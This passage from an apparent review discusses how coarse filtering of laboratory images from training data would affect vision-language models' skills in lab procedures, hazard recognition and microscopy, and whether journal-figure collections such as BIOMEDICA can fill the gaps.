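| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Average of all eight models | 37.5% | 19.3% |
| Undergraduates | 31.0% | not tested |

The best models nearly matched the PhD-level group, although five people are too few for a precise comparison. Giving the models wrong pictures roughly halved their scores, so they use the pictures. The drop may overstate how much the right pictures help, because a wrong picture can mislead a model that would have guessed sensibly with no picture.

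GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, including their own, which could bias the ranking. But when two experts re-marked about a fifth of Claude's answers, their average score in each subject area was within 1.4 points of the automatic average.

The models did worst on the steps after a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, averaging 34.9%. The three best models' most common faults were misreading the evidence and recommending an action that conflicted with it. More laboratory pictures in training might reduce the misreadings, but they would do less for the conflicting recommendations, which are a failure of reasoning.

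Older results suggest which skills depend most on ordinary photographs. The models that Alampara and colleagues tested in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 77% at identifying laboratory equipment, 35% on mass spectra and nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, and 24% on images from atomic force microscopes, which map a surface with a fine probe. These scores are out of date because current models are much stronger. The contrast is still informative because photographs of equipment are common on the web, while captions that explain a spectrum are probably rare. A coarse laboratory filter would remove the photographs that help models identify equipment, the task they did best.

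The same models usually did better when they received information as text. When Alampara and colleagues wrote out the peak positions in X-ray diffraction patterns instead of showing the graph, performance rose by nearly 35%. Models therefore fail some scientific tasks because they have trouble reading the image, even when they have the relevant knowledge.

### Recognising laboratory hazards

A model can't warn a student about an open bottle of solvent beside a flame unless it recognises the bottle, the flame and the danger. Hazard filters are most likely to remove the pictures that teach models to do this.

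An early test, *LabSafety Bench* (2024), is mostly text. It used 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios, and no model answered everything correctly. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) turned the scenarios into pictures. GPT-5 wrote a structured list of the objects in each scene, with their condition and positions, and an image generator drew the scene from the list. After checks, they had 1,207 pictures of 362 scenarios, 37.4% of them hazardous.

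They asked seven models whether each scene was hazardous, using either the picture or the written list. These are the F1 scores for four of them:

| Model | Picture only | Written list only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 |

A program that called every picture hazardous would score 0.54, and the first two models scored only slightly higher from pictures. Both could clearly apply the safety rules, since they did so well with the written lists. The lists made the task even easier by naming only the objects that mattered.

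Gemini's advantage comes partly from the method, because Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check the generated pictures and kept only those in which it detected the intended hazards. They had rejected GPT-5.2 Pro for this job because it agreed with human checkers only 21.3% of the time. It treated a laboratory as hazardous if there was a container for biological waste, even one in its proper place. A training-data filter that relied on the same judgement would remove pictures of correct practice.

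Extra training helped smaller models recognize hazards. Chakraborty and colleagues trained three of them on 841 of the artificial pictures, rewarding each model for listing the objects in a scene before judging it. They then tested the models on 21 real photographs from the web, 13 of which showed hazards. Before the training, each model found one of the 13. Afterwards, two found four and the third found seven, with no false alarms. Scores on general questions about pictures changed by no more than three points.

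The numbers are tiny, and the reward for listing objects may account for part of the improvement. But the result suggests that a few hundred suitable pictures can teach a model a skill it barely learned from general web training. If a hazard filter discards the few accident photographs on the web, developers can't easily replace them, because photographing a chemical spill safely means staging one under supervision, which is expensive and which an institution may forbid.

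### What specialist images add

Microscopy provides further evidence that a modest amount of relevant material can make a large difference. *MicroVQA* (2025) tests whether models can interpret microscope images, propose explanations and suggest further experiments. It recommends extra training on images from scientific articles, which include fluorescence microscopy, electron microscopy and tissue slides.

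*MicroVQA++* (2025) applied a similar idea by training small vision-language models on microscopy questions, which raised the average scores of two of them by 22.7% and 27.5%. These gains are relative, so an increase of 27.5% would take a model from 40% to 51%. The larger of the two models, with 4 billion parameters, matched the strongest commercial models on the original test. Some of the gain may come from practice with similar questions, but the commercial models, including GPT-5, had struggled with microscopy even though they do well on ordinary pictures.

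Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection, *BIOMEDICA*, by extracting more than 24 million image-text pairs from over 6 million open-access articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research. They also released CLIP models trained further on these pairs. *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025) describes the collection's contents, which include medical scans, microscopy, chemical structures, diagrams and maps.

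### Whether specialist collections can replace the lost pictures

A developer could accept a coarse filter on web images and add journal figures, textbook illustrations and licensed collections afterwards. The case for this is strong because journal figures come with detailed descriptions, and Wen and colleagues found that descriptive captions make CLIP less dependent on how often a concept appears in its training data. For some subjects, filtering web images may also remove little of value, since DataComp's models scored close to chance on cancer slides even without filtering.

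The frequency formula suggests when this would work. Suppose the web has 200 pictures of a specialist staining technique and a filter leaves 20. If journals add 2,000, the model has about ten times as many as before filtering and should gain around 10 points when b is 10. Now suppose a filter leaves 5,000 of 50,000 pictures of centrifuges and journals add another 5,000. The model then has a fifth of the original number, a loss of 7 points instead of 10. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a journal figure is as useful for training as a web picture. They illustrate that specialist collections can more than replace the lost pictures of rare research subjects but may only partly replace those of ordinary equipment.

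Coverage is therefore the main weakness. Journal figures mostly show results, such as stained tissue or a graph, and less often the bench where someone obtained them. BIOMEDICA covers medicine and the life sciences, so it would help little with mechanical engineering or school physics. Journals also publish few pictures of failed experiments, badly assembled apparatus or students without goggles. Li and colleagues had to build their test from original laboratory records, and needed 22 contributors with practical experience to turn these into 756 questions.

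A second web corpus wouldn't fill the gap either. Udandarao and colleagues found that subjects rare in one web collection tend to be rare in the others, even though the builders chose their pictures in very different ways. More than two-thirds of the subjects they counted were very rare in every collection.

BIOMEDICA is open, and using it takes fewer resources than its size suggests. At 27 terabytes, it is too large for most users to store, but Lozano and colleagues let developers stream it during training and select particular kinds of image, such as tissue slides. The microscopy and safety experiments also show that small models can benefit greatly from specialist pictures, so a coarse web filter may have little effect on a university group building a microscopy assistant.

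Many smaller developers of general-purpose models start from finished datasets and may not know which subjects an earlier filter removed. They can add specialist images only for the gaps they have noticed, whereas a large company can pay specialists to test its model in dozens of fields and then license the missing images. Coarse filtering would therefore tend to increase large developers' advantage over small ones, although no study has measured this.

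Material added after filtering can also bring back the kind of hazardous content the filter was meant to remove. PubMed Central includes articles on virology and toxicology, and BIOMEDICA set out to extract all of its open-access articles. Some of their figures would be more useful to someone planning a weapon than a web photograph of glassware would be. A developer who removed the photographs and then added every journal figure could end up with a training set that is more dangerous and shows less of ordinary laboratories.

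The remedy is to filter the additions too, which should be easier than filtering the web because each BIOMEDICA image comes with information about its article, type and content. A developer could leave out figures on a short list of sensitive topics and keep the rest. Even full articles can be hard to sort, though, as the text filter's mistakes in *Deep Ignorance* show.

If a developer is willing to add harmless laboratory pictures from journals, laboratory pictures in general can't be the danger, which weakens the case for a coarse web filter. A better reason for such a filter is that web captions are often too poor for developers to easily tell harmful pictures from harmless ones, but that justifies removing only the doubtful pictures.

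### The uses most at risk

The ability to recognize laboratory hazards would probably decline first. It depends on photographs of real laboratories, and those that show hazards are scarce and seldom published in journals. Errors also matter more here than in most other uses, since a model that misses a hazard may give a student false confidence.

The next loss would be practical help at the bench. Someone who photographs a cloudy mixture and asks what went wrong needs a model that has seen many ordinary flasks, including untidy ones. The best models perform close to the PhD-level participants in *LabOPBench*, so filtering could now remove a useful ability. Models also need ordinary images to help with school teaching, because pupils use simple equipment that research articles rarely show.

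Image search and image generation for science would also be vulnerable. A CLIP model has to match a picture to the name of a technique directly, whereas a larger model can reason step by step about what an unfamiliar instrument does. Image generators need enough examples of a scientific instrument to draw it correctly, and Udandarao and colleagues found that generators often failed on rare objects such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

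Models should lose less of their ability to read microscope images, medical scans and chemical structures, provided that developers add the specialist collections. Their performance on questions they can answer from text alone should hardly drop.
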